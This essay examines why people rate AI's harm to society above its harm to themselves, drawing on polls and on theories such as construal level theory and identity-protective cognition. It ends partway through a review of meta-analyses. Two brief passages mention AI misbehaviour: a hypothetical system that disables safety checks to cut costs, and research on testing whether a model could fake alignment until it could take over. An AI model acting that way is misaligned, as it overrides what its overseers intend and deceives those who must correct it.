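# Why people judge AI's future differently in general and for themselves

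## How the same person can give different answers about AI

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to harm their country often expect less harm from it in their own lives. US polls have found this repeatedly, using quite different questions. In an October 2026 Ipsos poll of 2,545 American adults for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57 percent said AI is bad for society and 42 percent said it is good (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). When asked about themselves, 50 percent said AI is good for them personally and 49 percent said it is bad.

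A societal judgment is what a person expects AI to do to the country, the economy or people in general, and a personal judgment is what they expect it to do to their own job or life. The difference between the two is the self–society gap. In the October poll, the share answering "bad" was eight points lower on the personal question than on the societal one.

Someone who expects AI to harm society but not themselves is not necessarily mistaken, because the two predictions are about different things. Suppose that AI eliminates one job in ten over the next decade. Every worker could correctly say that AI will destroy jobs, and nine in ten could correctly add that it will not destroy theirs. But if every worker were certain of keeping their job, one in ten would be wrong, and an interview with any one worker would not reveal whether that worker was among them. Predictions about society also cover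 harms that hardly anyone would count as a personal loss, such as a less trustworthy press.

The main psychological theories that bear on why the same person can give different answers about AI are construal level theory and identity-protective cognition. Construal level theory links distance to abstract thinking, though a large replication in 2026 put it in doubt. Identity-protective cognition means handling evidence in ways that keep a person in good standing with their group. Testing either theory requires using the words "abstract" and "concrete" more precisely than people do in everyday speech.

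### Four ways in which two questions can differ

A question about AI and the economy in 2045 seems more abstract than one about whether an AI system will take over one's own invoicing work next year. The two questions differ in how far off the event is, whom it affects and how detailed the description is. If only one of them names a politician, they also differ in their political associations. When someone answers them differently, a researcher can't tell which difference was responsible without changing one thing at a time.

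The same person can rate AI's risks differently depending on whom the question is about. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*) asked 2,519 American adults how risky AI will be for society, for the average American and for "you personally", with the same five answers each time. The share choosing one of the two highest ratings was 48.6 percent for society, 34.7 percent for the average American and 24.1 percent for oneself. At least about a quarter of the respondents must therefore have rated AI as highly risky for society and less so for themselves. Roughly half of the drop is between society and the average American, rather than between the average American and oneself. Ratings of benefit barely differed (25.5, 22.7 and 25.3 percent), which counts against the idea that people give milder answers about themselves on every subject.

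To test whether the time horizon changes people's answers, a survey could ask whether AI's effect on society will be positive or negative over the next 10 years, then ask the same question about the next 20. Two polls from early 2026 come close to this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 42 percent of Americans expected a negative effect on the United States over the next decade and 17 percent expected a positive one. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 40 percent expected a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16 percent expected a positive one. Doubling the horizon seems to have made little difference, although the wording was not identical.

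Whether a question is about the present or the future may matter more. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, pessimism about AI's future exceeded concern about the present by 14 points. That gap is hard to interpret because respondents have some experience of today's AI but can only guess at future AI, which they may expect to be far more powerful. Even when two questions differ only in the date, comparing the answers does not isolate the effect of distance in time, because the technology changes too.

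Logic doesn't require people to give the same answer about society and about themselves, but it sometimes does when two versions of a question differ only in detail. For example, the question "How likely is it that criminals will use AI to shut down a large city's essential services by 2030?" describes the same event if the words "such as power, water, hospitals or anything else" are added after "services". Someone who gives the longer version a higher probability has made a mistake.

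Researchers who compare general and detailed descriptions often change the event as well as the level of detail. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), participants rated their concern about twelve named areas of AI risk and then responded to ten described applications. The researchers matched "ethical implications" with AI-enabled public surveillance, and psychological and cognitive impacts with an AI assistant that manages a person's tasks and routines. Surveillance is one of many ethical problems, so a person could worry about it much more or much less than about the general category without being inconsistent.

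The remaining difference is whether the wording signals a political side. Adding "as Democrats in Congress propose" or "as Republicans in Congress propose" to the question "Should the government test powerful AI models before companies release them?" makes it partisan, even though the policy is the same. Some people will use the label to judge whether the policy is good, and others to judge what people like them are supposed to think. Views on AI may still be less tied to party than views on older issues. When Ipsos (2026) asked which party Americans trusted to do a better job on AI, 26 percent named the Democrats, 19 percent the Republicans and 49 percent neither. The "neither" figure was the highest for any of the poll's thirteen issues, which included corruption and the cost of living.

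Published comparisons rarely separate these differences. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) produced a much-quoted result: 70 percent of adults thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, while 30 percent of employed adults were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. The true gap between people's views about society and about themselves may be much smaller than these 40 points, because the two figures measure different things. Fewer openings is a milder event than an obsolete job, and expecting something is different from being concerned about it. The first figure also includes adults without jobs, but this makes little difference, since 71 percent of white-collar and 73 percent of blue-collar workers also expected fewer opportunities.

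### Which future people have in mind

"The effects of AI" can mean anything from a chatbot that drafts emails to human extinction, and people have different attitudes to different effects. Four kinds of future come up most often in the research.

The nearest issue is daily use of AI for tasks such as searching, writing and getting medical advice. Only 34 percent of Americans in the October poll saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier. Job loss comes next, and 65 percent saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. The third issue is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. The last is loss of human control, in which the AI system itself acts against people's wishes, with human extinction as the extreme case.

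The boundary between misuse and loss of control depends on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. If an AI system helps a criminal rob a bank at the criminal's request, it has followed its user's intentions, and the problem lies with the user. Alignment has failed if a company tells a system to cut costs and it disables the safety checks, which nobody wanted. People with alignment concerns worry that such failures will happen, perhaps in systems too capable for anyone to correct.

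Poll questions do not always separate people misusing AI from AI acting on its own. In the October poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, but some of them may have pictured a criminal with an AI tool and others an AI system acting alone. When pollsters do separate the two, people worry more about misuse. The computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting in September 2026 on Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second poll with that title, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humans. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) described most Americans as worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

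The share of people who expect AI to cause human extinction depends heavily on how the question is asked. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that 73 percent of respondents in the September Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In the ABC poll, 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters, described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27 percent called extinction from AI likely. Roser takes the 73 percent to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That reading is fair, but someone who puts the risk at one in a hundred can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" and still not call extinction likely.

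Jain's title also overstates the result. Only 6 percent of the voters named AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Because voters could name only two issues, someone who chose the cost of groceries may still care about AI. The result does show that a person can believe catastrophe is likely without making AI a top political priority, which matters to anyone who uses one to measure the other.

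These futures are all less remote than they were a few years ago. By late 2026 AI systems write software, prove new theorems and carry out long tasks with little human direction. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 percent of American adults use chatbots and 38 percent of employed adults use them for work tasks. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51 percent said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Older studies of AI as a "distant" technology may therefore be a poor guide to how people think about it now.

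### How to read the evidence

A survey can show how many people give a particular answer to a particular wording at a given time, but only if its sample resembles the population. The safest way to get such a sample is to select people at random, though many cheap polls use panels that anyone can join. Roser cites one such poll in which a fifth of American adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. Pew then put the question to a randomly recruited panel, and only 3 percent of that age group agreed.

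Even a random sample differs from the population by chance. Pollsters report a margin of error, which is half the width of a confidence interval. If a poll were repeated many times, 95 percent of the 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from it would contain the true value. Quinnipiac's margin was 3.3 points for all 1,397 adults and 4.3 points for the 800 who were employed. The interval is therefore about 67 to 73 percent for the 70 percent of adults who expected fewer jobs, and about 26 to 34 percent for the 30 percent of employed adults who were concerned about their own jobs. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, but it could easily explain the one-point gap between "good for me" and "bad for me" in the October poll, where the margin was 2 points.

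The margin of error does not cover the effects of question wording. When Pew asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI, it offered a middle answer, which 37 percent chose. Only 9 percent said they were more excited, while 42 percent in the ABC poll called AI good for society. Much of that difference probably comes from Pew's middle answer and from its asking about excitement, rather than from a drop in support.

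An ordinary survey also cannot show causes. Suppose that people who use AI every day worry less about their jobs. Using AI may have calmed them, or calm people may have been more willing to try it. A vignette experiment avoids this problem by assigning people at random to read different short texts and then comparing their answers. Random assignment makes the groups about equally calm or anxious at the start, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the texts. Ipsos already divides its sample at random to fit in more questions. One half judged the parties on AI and taxes, and the other half judged them on crime and schools. If Ipsos had asked both halves the AI question, with party names for one half and without them for the other, the poll would have included an experiment on party labels. Such experiments usually measure answers given minutes after reading, and those answers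 may not last.

To compare results from different scales, researchers use the standardised effect, written d. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

The figures from Eom and colleagues can illustrate this, although they compare two answers from the same people rather than two groups. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating of risk is about 3.5 for society and 2.8 for oneself, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives a d of roughly 0.65. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If two groups differ by a d of 0.2, a randomly chosen member of the higher group will outscore a randomly chosen member of the lower group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were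 no difference. With a d of 0.8, this happens about 71 times in 100.

Measuring a small effect precisely requires a large sample. If an experiment with 50 people in each group finds a d of 0.2, the confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the true effect could be sizeable, absent or reversed. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval narrows to about 0.11 to 0.29.

Small studies can also mislead because journals have long preferred positive results. With 50 people per group, the measured effect must reach a d of about 0.4 before its confidence interval excludes zero. If the true effect is 0.2, every positive result that meets this threshold is at least double the true effect, and studies that fall short tend to stay unpublished. This alone can make a dozen small experiments agree with one another.

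In a registered replication, researchers repeat an earlier study after publicly recording their hypothesis, sample size and analysis, and they commit to reporting the result whatever it is. Often many laboratories take part, which makes the sample much larger. This is why one registered replication can outweigh a long list of small studies. It can still be wrong, because the original materials may no longer work on today's participants or may never have measured what the theory is about. Defenders of a theory that fails a replication usually argue one or the other.

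## The explanations on offer and what each predicts

Construal level theory is the broadest explanation of why people judge AI in general differently from AI in their own lives, because it covers differences of date, place, person and likelihood with a single mechanism. It also faces the most serious challenge, because it failed a large replication by Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (*Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction*, 2025; published in a journal in 2026). The psychologists who developed the theory dispute what the result means. Several other explanations compete with it, and some people may answer the two questions differently simply because AI will affect them differently from their neighbours.

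### Construal level theory

A construal is how a person mentally represents something. Trope and Liberman, in *Temporal Construal* (2003), distinguish high-level construals, which keep only the gist of an event, from low-level construals, which include its details and circumstances. A feature is high-level if changing it would change what the event means. For example, the topic of a lecture is high-level, but its location is low-level because moving it to a less convenient room leaves it the same lecture.

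Psychological distance is how far something seems from oneself in the here and now. Trope and Liberman's later review, *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), lists four kinds: distance in time, distance in space, social distance and hypotheticality, or how far something is from being real. Wakslak, Trope and colleagues (2006) treated probability as a form of distance, so an unlikely event should seem far away even if it would happen tomorrow on one's own street. Other people are more socially distant than oneself, so in the theory's terms a question about AI's effect on the country is more distant than a question about one's own job.

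Trope and Liberman suggest that distance leads to abstract thinking out of habit, though they call this explanation speculative. People usually know few details about distant events and can often put off thinking about them. They get used to thinking about the distant future in outline, and they go on doing so when it no longer makes sense. People might describe 2045 more vaguely than next month simply because they know less about it, but Trope and Liberman make the stronger claim that people who have exactly the same information about both dates will still think about the later one more abstractly.

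In their early studies, participants described activities such as reading a science fiction book, imagining that they would do them either tomorrow or next year. They more often described why they would do the activity if it was next year (a high-level description, such as "broadening my horizons"), and how they would do it if it was tomorrow (a low-level one, such as "flipping pages"). Other participants chose between two ready-made descriptions for each of 19 activities, such as "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock" for locking a door. They too chose the purpose more often when the activity was further away in time.

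The shift from "how" to "why" should affect choices, because an action's purpose determines how desirable it is and its means determine how feasible it is. Trope and Liberman count feasibility as the lower-level consideration, since people mostly care how hard something is only if they want it. In one study, students at Tel Aviv University chose course assignments that were either easy (with readings in Hebrew) or hard (with readings in English), and either interesting or dull. They had a week for each assignment, whether it began immediately or nine weeks later. They put ease ahead of interest for the immediate assignment and did the reverse for the later one. In another study, participants planned 67.5 hours of activities for the following week and 81.5 hours for a week a year away, as if they would have more time then.

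Bets showed a similar pattern. Participants offered the most money for likely but small wins when the gamble took place that day, and for unlikely but large wins when it took place two months later. This may not carry over from wins to losses. If it did, people would give more weight to a small chance of an AI catastrophe when the catastrophe seemed far off, because they would focus on the size of the loss and neglect the odds.

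Distance in time should also affect predictions. People have good reason to be less certain about the distant future, but their doubts often come from considering the details, and someone who leaves those out may feel as sure about the next decade as about next week. In *Predicting the Near and Distant Future*, Liberman and Trope (2006) found that participants were more confident in theory-based predictions about psychology experiments when the experiments were further in the future. When participants predicted their own scores on distant tests, they ignored whether the questions would be multiple choice or open-ended and relied on how well they thought they knew the subject.

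Predictions about other people changed in a similar way. Israeli students read an essay in favour of withdrawing from Lebanon, and some learned that the writer had been told to take that side. These students allowed for the instruction when predicting the writer's behaviour the next day, but did so little or not at all when predicting it a year later. Someone who thinks about AI in this way might confidently forecast that it will replace lawyers, but hesitate to predict which tasks a particular law firm will hand over to it next month.

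### An AI tutor next month and in twenty years

Suppose a school plans to introduce an AI tutor for mathematics. It adapts to each child, runs on a tablet and sends the teacher a weekly report. Some parents read that it will arrive next month, and others read the same description with a date twenty years away.

If construal level theory is right, the parents who expect the tutor next month will mostly think about how it will work, such as who sets up the tablet and whether their child will use it before dinner. The parents who read the later date will think more about what the tutor is for, such as giving every child a patient teacher, and about whether children should learn from machines at all. They may also be more confident in their predictions, because they don't consider practical problems such as broken tablets.

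A weighted average captures what the theory implies about how attractive the tutor seems:

V = w × H + (1 − w) × L

Here V is the tutor's value to a parent, H is the value of its high-level features, L is the value of its low-level features, and w is the weight on the high-level features, between 0 and 1. The further away the tutor is in time, the larger w is. Suppose w is 0.3 for next month and 0.8 for twenty years away, and parents value features on a scale from −10 to 10. A parent who loves the idea (H = 8) but dreads the logins (L = −4) values the tutor at −0.4 next month and 5.6 in twenty years. Another parent dislikes the idea of machines teaching children (H = −6) but would welcome free help with homework (L = 5). That parent values the tutor at 1.7 next month and −3.8 in twenty years. As the tutor's arrival gets closer, the first parent becomes less keen on it and the second becomes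 keener.

This comparison would be a flawed experiment because the later date also suggests better technology and makes the children who use the tutor more socially distant, since today's pupils will be adults by then. A cleaner test would compare next month with next year.

### Why nearness need not mean more worry

According to construal level theory, how close an event is affects what people attend to, and whether they worry more about a close event depends on what they notice. A close danger therefore need not alarm people more than a distant one. Trope and Liberman give the example of a student who copies from a neighbour's exam. The abstract description "cheating" sounds worse than a concrete description of peeking at someone's answers, so they predict that the act will seem worse when it is further away and people think of it more abstractly. In one study they review, participants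 expected a good day to be better, and a bad day worse, if it was a year away rather than tomorrow.

Nearness could increase worry in one way under the theory. Trope and Liberman accept that feelings usually attach to concrete details, which would give feelings more weight in judgments about near events. But they think this tendency has exceptions. When participants wanted a film that would put them in a good mood, funniness mattered more in choosing a film for the distant future than for the near future, because being funny was then the film's whole purpose. By the same reasoning, if AI mainly means something frightening to a person, the fear should count for more when the person thinks about AI in the distant future. Trope and Liberman concede that the evidence for this exception is thin, since funniness is much milder than pain or hunger.

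Other researchers connect nearness with stronger feelings. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* addresses a separate claim, that people feel less distress about the suffering of future people, and notes that near events are easier to imagine vividly. If an experiment gives an AI risk an earlier date and participants become more worried, the result fits that claim and doesn't require construal level theory. Evidence for construal level theory would have to show that the earlier date made people think more concretely, and that this made them worry more.

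The same difficulty arises with the self–society gap. Perhaps most people think the gist of AI is bad (machines replacing people) but the details are pleasant (an email that takes seconds to write). They would then judge AI more harshly for society than for themselves, as they do in polls. But if they saw the gist as "progress" and the details as irritating chatbots, they should judge AI more harshly for themselves. The theory cannot predict the direction of the gap until someone measures what people take the gist of AI to be. The study of good and bad days also suggests that distance should exaggerate both benefits and risks, but only the risk ratings showed a clear gap in the survey by Eom and colleagues.

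### Hanson's near and far modes

The economist Robin Hanson turned construal level theory into a general account of how people imagine the future. In *Near-Far Summary* he condenses it into the rule that near aspects of a thing bring other near aspects to mind, and far aspects bring other far ones. In LessWrong's *near far thinking*, the near aspects include "here", "now" and "me", along with likely events and incidental detail. The far aspects include "there", "then" and "them", unlikely events, broad categories and ideals. Hanson calls the two ways of thinking "near mode" and "far mode".

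The rule comes largely from Trope and Liberman, who hold that thinking of an event as distant in one respect leads people to think of it as distant in others. Hanson applies it to the distant future and asks what mistakes would follow. *Our Thinking*, Arjun Panickssery's collection of Hanson's blog posts, includes several from 2008 to 2010 on this subject. Hanson argues in them that because the future is far away in time, people imagine it as distant in other ways too. They set it in outer space, divide its inhabitants into a few sharply different groups, and expect each group to act as one and fight for its principles, as in a war between robots and humans. He argues that people also trust simple theories of the future too much and neglect the possibility that it will contain a great variety of creatures leading fairly ordinary lives.

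Hanson also claims that people have weaker emotions about far things, so that in far mode even human extinction can seem like "no big deal". Together with his claim about robot wars, this predicts that a person may find an AI catastrophe easy to believe in and still feel very little about it. Construal level theory does not make this prediction. It might describe some voters in Jain's survey who thought extinction likely but prioritized other issues, although the limit of two issues may be enough to explain their answers.

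Much of this is conjecture. The experiments behind construal level theory mostly concern lectures, films and assignments that are weeks or months away, and Hanson extends them to civilisations that may be centuries away. Some of his links are little more than free association, such as the suggestion that people picture the future as blue because distant objects look blue. He also credits the theory with explaining "most biases I know and care about". That breadth is a reason for doubt, because nearly everything has both near and far aspects, and anyone looking for an explanation can choose whichever fits. An AI system that might escape human control next year is near in time, and it might be running on a person's own phone, but it is also hypothetical. The theory doesn't predict whether people will think about it in near or far mode. Hanson also points out that a bias towards expecting something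 does not make it false.

He applies the same idea to experts in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he advises against believing AI researchers who say human-level AI is 50 years away. He argues that people are consistently overconfident about abstract, distant things, and that researchers give different dates if asked instead, for example, when most people will lose their jobs. But overconfidence can make a forecast too early or too late, and progress since then has made 50 years look much too long.

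Järviniemi (2024), in *Near-mode thinking on AI*, describes moving from one mode to the other. Repeating the standard arguments about AI risk turned out to be very different from designing the exact tests that would show whether GPT-5 was capable enough to pretend to be aligned until it could take over. Järviniemi noticed a large shift in thinking after starting to work on such problems. The work presumably also brought new knowledge, so it is hard to say how much of the shift came from the change of mode.

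### Yudkowsky's separate mode for extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggests in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) that the size of a catastrophe can change how people think about it, whatever its distance. He writes that talk of human extinction seems to move people into a "separate magisterium", a domain with its own rules. People who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive. They discuss the end of the world calmly and predict it in detail without feeling they need any expertise. He thinks this happens because people evaluate descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Human extinction would include the deaths of their own families, but the phrase reminds them of novels, films and prophecies.

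Hanson and Yudkowsky both describe people who are strangely calm about extinction, but they explain the calm differently. If it comes from distance, as Hanson suggests, giving extinction an early date should make people take it more personally. If it comes from the phrase "human extinction", as Yudkowsky suggests, an early date may do little, and describing the deaths of particular people and places would work better.

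Yudkowsky calls his remark anecdotal and says no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks existed when he wrote. Someone who talks calmly about extinction may also have thought about it carefully and concluded that nothing they do will make a difference. Yudkowsky also cautions that any true but uncomfortable idea will resemble the product of some psychological error, and this applies to every explanation here. A theory of why people worry about AI can't settle whether AI is dangerous, because that depends on facts about AI.

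### Identity-protective cognition

Identity-protective cognition explains people's beliefs by what they stand to lose if they disagree with their group, rather than by how they picture an event, as construal level theory does. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, used the idea to explain why Americans disagree about climate change. His argument starts by comparing the harm a person risks by being wrong about the climate with the harm they risk by disagreeing with their group.

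One person's votes and purchases are too small to noticeably affect the climate, so being wrong about climate science does that person no harm. But in communities where a position on climate change has become a sign of what kind of person someone is, disagreeing with everyone else can do a person serious harm, because they may seem strange or obnoxious to the friends and colleagues they depend on. It therefore makes sense for them to give more credit to evidence that supports the group's view and to look harder for faults in the rest, and they may do this without being aware of it. In *Bounded rationality*, Kahan describes this as a form of reasoning, not a breakdown of it. But when everyone reasons this way, a society that has to make decisions together cannot agree on the facts.

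The essay's title refers to the rival view that people misjudge risks because they have limited knowledge and reasoning ability. If that were the main problem, people who reason better should be closer to the scientific consensus, whichever group they belong to. Kahan instead expects skilled reasoners from opposing groups to disagree more than less skilled ones, and he cites experiments in support. A person who is good with numbers can find the flaw in an unwelcome study and can also defend a welcome study that has the same flaw. Someone who is bad with numbers can do neither, and so is less able to dismiss evidence that goes against their group.

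Kahan's argument about the personal consequences of holding a belief implies that group loyalty should bias people's judgments about society more than their judgments about themselves, though he does not draw this inference himself. Suppose an illustrator's friends all believe that AI image generators are ruining the economy for creative workers. The illustrator's opinion will not change the economy, but disagreeing with those friends could mean losing some of them. If the illustrator misjudges whether their own clients will switch to AI, however, they might retrain too late.

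Identity-protective cognition applies only where a group has a recognisable position and membership matters to people. The group can be a profession or a circle of friends, but most research concerns political parties, and it isn't clear that American parties have given their supporters much of a position on AI to conform to. About half of the respondents in the Ipsos poll trusted neither party to handle AI. If AI becomes a partisan issue, the theory predicts that opinions will divide along party lines, most sharply among the most capable reasoners.

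Evidence that people follow party cues doesn't prove that they are protecting their identities, because some may trust a party to judge a policy as a patient trusts a doctor to judge a treatment.

Construal level theory also allows for political division. Trope and Liberman expect values and ideologies to influence people's plans more when an event is distant, and the specifics of the situation to matter more as it approaches. Hanson quotes a summary of four studies, on topics such as euthanasia and universal health care, that fits this. A stranger's views affected participants' opinions when they thought about an issue concretely, but when they thought about it abstractly, their opinions reflected the ideological values they had reported earlier. If this holds for AI, Democrats and Republicans should disagree less about a data centre opening next year than about AI in 2045. Kahan's argument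 gives no reason to expect this, unless the nearer event also gives people a personal stake in being right.

### Comparative optimism and the third-person effect

Comparative optimism means judging one's own chance of a bad event to be lower than that of similar people. In a 1980 study by the psychologist Neil Weinstein, 258 college students compared their chances of experiencing 42 life events with their classmates' chances. On average, they rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones.

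The students could not all have been right, because differences from an average must cancel out. But most people can have a below-average risk. If AI threatened only one worker in ten, the other nine would all be safer than average. To detect a bias, a researcher therefore has to look at the size of the differences as well as how many people say they are safer than others.

Weinstein found that people were more optimistic about events they thought they could control and events for which they had a stereotype of the typical victim. Both conditions seem likely to apply to AI and jobs. A translator may plan to stay employed by learning to use AI tools, and may imagine that the translators who lose their jobs will be the ones who refuse to learn.

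Comparative optimism can explain only part of the self–society gap, because it concerns how people see themselves compared with similar people. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, it could account only for the drop between the average American and oneself, which was a little under half of the total. The general pattern also appears outside AI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *red teaming existential risk from ai*, quotes a writer who says that "private optimism" about one's own future is common alongside "public despair" about the country's.

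Optimism and abstract thinking can lead to similar choices, which makes them easy to confuse. Trope and Liberman use the Tel Aviv assignments to distinguish them. Optimistic students might expect a hard assignment to be easier in nine weeks, which would make the hard, interesting assignment more attractive. Optimism would not make the easy, dull assignment less attractive, yet the students' preference for it also fell.

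The third-person effect is people's tendency to expect a persuasive message to influence others more than it influences them. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named it in 1983. In one of his examples, from the Second World War, Japanese aircraft dropped leaflets on Iwo Jima urging a unit of Black American soldiers not to risk their lives for white men. The white officers withdrew the unit the next day because they expected the leaflets to influence the soldiers, although there was no evidence that the leaflets had done so.

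Someone may believe that AI-generated propaganda will corrupt elections but feel confident that they would see through it themselves. They might then support strict rules on AI to protect people they consider more gullible. The third-person effect does not predict a gap for job loss, because losing a job has nothing to do with being persuaded. If the effect is an important cause of the self–society gap, the gap should be wider for misinformation than for unemployment.

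### Availability and real differences in exposure

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which is called the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky illustrates it with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. More English words have R as their third letter than as their first, but most participants guessed the reverse, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. News coverage can also make some examples easier to think of than others. Yudkowsky cites a 1979 study in which people's errors about how often different causes of death occur correlated strongly (0.85 and 0.89) with how selectively two newspapers reported them.

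A worker may have read about thousands of layoffs that companies attributed to AI without seeing any at their own workplace. Examples of harm to the country then come to mind more easily than examples of harm to the worker. This would produce a self–society gap even in people who have no particular wish to feel safe and who think about both questions equally concretely.

Availability also suggests that experience with AI could either raise or lower people's expectations of it. Yudkowsky describes research on people who live on flood plains and seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Someone who has used a chatbot for years, and has seen nothing worse than an invented quotation, may set a similar limit on what AI could do. A programmer who has watched an AI system complete a week's work overnight may set that limit much higher.

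Some of the gap may reflect real differences in people's circumstances rather than their psychology. A roofer and a medical transcriptionist who agree about AI's effect on the economy should still give different answers about their own jobs. Retired people have no job to lose, so their accurate answers can lower the average personal risk reported in a survey of all adults.

Researchers who ask the right questions can work out how much of the gap real differences in exposure could explain. Suppose a representative sample of workers estimates that AI will eliminate 20 percent of current jobs within ten years. If they also put their own chance of losing their job to AI in that time at 20 percent on average, there is no overall gap to explain, however much individuals differ. If their average is 8 percent, they must be underestimating the risk to themselves, overestimating the risk to everyone,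 or both. Differences between occupations cannot explain the 12-point gap, because the sample includes all the occupations.

### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations come from research on other subjects, so we have to extend them to predict opinions about AI. More than one can also apply to the same person, who could be optimistic about their own job, loyal to a party and unable to think of anyone AI has replaced.

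Party cues test identity-protective cognition most directly, because most of the other explanations give little reason for a party label to change anyone's answer. Comparing occupations is the best test of real exposure, but it requires a measure of how much of each job AI can do. People in different occupations also differ in education, politics and how much they use AI. Experience with AI is the hardest to interpret. Even if using AI makes people less worried about their jobs, that may be because they feel more in control, because they remember mostly harmless uses, or because their skills have actually made their jobs safer.

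In the table, an event moves "closer" when it has an earlier date or affects people more like the respondent, and everything else about it stays the same.

| Explanation | An event moves closer | A person gains experience of AI | Party cues appear | Occupation varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construal level theory | People attend more to details and feasibility. Worry rises only if the details seem worse than the gist. | Thinking becomes more concrete, and worry could go either way. | Ideology matters more for distant events than for near ones. | Answers differ only if AI seems closer or more concrete in some jobs. |
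| Near and far modes (Hanson) | Feelings become stronger, and predictions become less sweeping and less confident. | People think more in near mode, with more attention to practical detail. | Simple principles have more influence in far mode. | People whose work involves AI think about it more in near mode. |
| Separate mode for extinction (Yudkowsky) | Little changes while the description is still "human extinction". | Little changes in how people discuss extinction. | No clear prediction. | No clear prediction. |
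| Identity-protective cognition | Nothing changes, unless people now pay a personal price for being wrong. | Little changes where a belief signals group membership. | Answers move towards the person's own party, most of all among skilled reasoners. | Societal judgments follow the shared view of the profession, if it has one. |
| Comparative optimism | People still rate their own risk below that of similar people. | Optimism grows if people feel more in control, and shrinks if AI has harmed them. | No effect. | In every occupation, people on average think they are safer than their colleagues. |
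| Third-person effect | The gap narrows as the other people become more like oneself. | The gap widens if people become surer that they can spot AI-generated persuasion. | People expect the other party's supporters to be easier to mislead. | Little effect on judgments about job loss. |
| Availability | Worry rises if examples come to mind more easily. | Harmless use reduces worry, and seeing AI replace someone increases it. | Cues matter only if they bring different examples to mind. | Worry is highest where people have seen or heard of layoffs. |
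| Real differences in exposure | Answers follow the true change in risk, which may be lower for an earlier deadline. | Answers change if people learn something or their real risk changes. | No effect. | Personal judgments follow how much of the job AI can do, while societal judgments stay similar. |

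## Laboratory tests of whether distance makes thought abstract

Construal level theory holds that distance makes people think more abstractly (the direct effect), which changes their judgments or choices (downstream effects). People could judge near and distant events differently for many reasons, so the theory depends on whether the direct effect exists. Researchers most often measure that effect with a questionnaire about everyday activities.

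### The Behavior Identification Form

The Behavior Identification Form lists 25 activities and gives two descriptions of each. For "taking a test", the concrete description is "answering questions" (how one does it) and the abstract description is "showing one's knowledge" (why one does it). Participants choose the description they prefer, and their score is the number of abstract descriptions they choose. The psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner published the form in 1989 to measure lasting differences between people. Construal level researchers adapted it by asking participants to imagine doing the activities at a near or distant time or place.

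The Behavior Identification Form covers only part of what the theory means by abstraction. According to the theory, abstract thinkers also use broader categories and attend to wholes rather than parts, and the form measures neither. But scores do rise when people think more abstractly. Calderon and colleagues tested five measures of abstraction by telling participants to imagine events in abstract or concrete terms. Only the Behavior Identification Form worked as intended, with a very large difference between the two groups (d = 1.42).

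### Four small studies

Liberman and Trope's 1998 experiment had only 32 participants, who imagined doing 19 of the activities either tomorrow or next year. Those who imagined doing them next year chose more abstract descriptions, and the effect was large (d = 0.92). In 2006, Fujita and colleagues asked 68 students in New York to imagine that they had just moved into an apartment and were doing 13 of the activities there. Some read that the apartment was about 3 miles away, and others that it was near Los Angeles, over 3,000 miles away. Students who imagined the distant apartment chose more abstract descriptions (d = 0.55).

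Two more studies from the same circle of researchers covered the remaining kinds of distance. One tested social distance with 34 participants, and the other tested likelihood with 26. Both effects were large (0.68 and 0.84).

Together, these results are weaker evidence than they seem individually. With 32 participants, the 1998 experiment could reach statistical significance only if it found a d of at least about 0.7. All four intervals barely excluded zero, with lower ends between 0.01 and 0.18. Even if the true effects were as large as the measured ones, studies this small would often miss them. The chance that all four would reach significance is about one in nine, so either the researchers were lucky or other attempts went unpublished.

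### The average of 125 studies

*The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. It included 125 studies of the direct effect of distance on abstraction. The average effect was 0.475, with a confidence interval from 0.405 to 0.545, measured in Hedges' g, a version of d corrected for small samples. The average was 0.469 for researchers who had worked in Trope's or Liberman's laboratory and 0.482 for independent researchers, so the result did not depend on one group's methods or loyalties.

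The average could still depend on which studies researchers published. To check this, Soderberg and colleagues drew a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect against its precision. Small studies are imprecise and should scatter widely on both sides of the average. If small studies with weak results go unpublished, one side of the plot will be emptier than the other. Soderberg and colleagues found this asymmetry. They then used trim and fill, which adds imaginary studies to the emptier side until the plot is symmetrical. This added 39 studies and lowered the average to 0.299.

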